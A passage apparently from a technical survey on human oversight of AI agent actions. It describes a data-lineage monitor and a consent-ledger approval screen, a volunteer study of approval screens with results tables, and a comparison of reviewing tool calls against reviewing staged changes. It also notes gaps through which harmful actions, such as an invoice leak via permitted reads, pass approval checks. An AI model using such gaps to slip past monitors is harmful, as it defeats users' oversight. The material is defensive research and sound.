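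- the user confirmed every destructive call,
- the agent never repeated a write that would have a further effect the second time,
- the agent read the current state before each change.

These rules would catch a payment the agent accidentally sent twice, but the invoice leak could pass all of them because none concerns where the data came from. Checking totals has a similar limitation. The spending limit in the design by Kodathala and colleagues can stop many small payments from adding up to a large one, but their threat model leaves out leaks through permitted reads.

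### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposes recording the *lineage* of each file, meaning the sources that may have contributed to it. If *L*(*x*) is the set of sources of *x*, and the agent writes file *z* after reading *x* and *y*, the record must satisfy

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*).

The record keeps every possible source, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. Lineage alone would not be enough to decide the invoice case, since the permitted totals also come from the invoice rows. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent produced the file. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown".

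The approval screen, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the file's history beside the pending action. Just above the buttons, it shows the combined consequence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The screen does not label the action a violation, so the user has to compare this statement with the original restriction. The user can open the events that support the statement.

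The researchers tested four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
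| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens, the log and the ledger, contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no benefit. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

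The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small language models, this reduced runs with harmful effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. When parts of the event record were missing and the monitor blocked every unknown case, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded.

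The study could not measure how often people would trust a wrong summary, because participants saw only correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor identified 107 of 120 violations. If users approved all 13 violations it missed and 24.2% of the others, they would approve about 32% overall, about the same as with the plain event log. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines two different tests and some of the missed cases would appear as "unknown".

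The researchers recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. Half the requests in their study were harmful, but they warn that harmful requests are rare in ordinary use and people may get used to approving everything.

### Choosing between calls and effects

Reviewing a call requires the reviewer to predict its consequences. Reviewing a staged change requires less foresight but often more reading.

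| | Reviewing the call | Reviewing the staged change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's task | Work out what the call will do | Judge everything that it changed |
| What can remain hidden | Scripts it starts and changes to what its names refer to | Data it read or sent, and what a changed program will do later |
| Where it works | Any action | Files and services that can hold a change |

A sequence of actions can change more files than a person can review. In a performance test by Zhong and colleagues, building part of the Linux operating system and editing its code left more than 100,000 files to apply, which their system did in 3.5 seconds. To make such a review manageable, a runtime would have to group the expected build files and highlight changes elsewhere, so the reviewer would again depend on a summary.

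Staged changes can also contain future actions. If an agent edits a script that runs every night, the reviewer sees the new text but has to predict what the script will do, much as when reviewing a call. The runtime can flag changes to programs and startup settings, and it can also stage the script's first run.

For a payment, it is usually better to review the call, because the amount and recipient describe most of the effect and no staged version exists. Staging is better for builds, installations and scripts whose commands reveal little about their effects. Neither method shows where the data in an outgoing message came from, so an agent that handles confidential files also needs a record of data lineage.

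If the agent deletes the logs with a tool that accepts only full paths, the choice hardly matters, because the call lists the files it will delete. If the agent runs `./cleanup.sh`, the owner should review the staged changes and block the script's network access while it runs.
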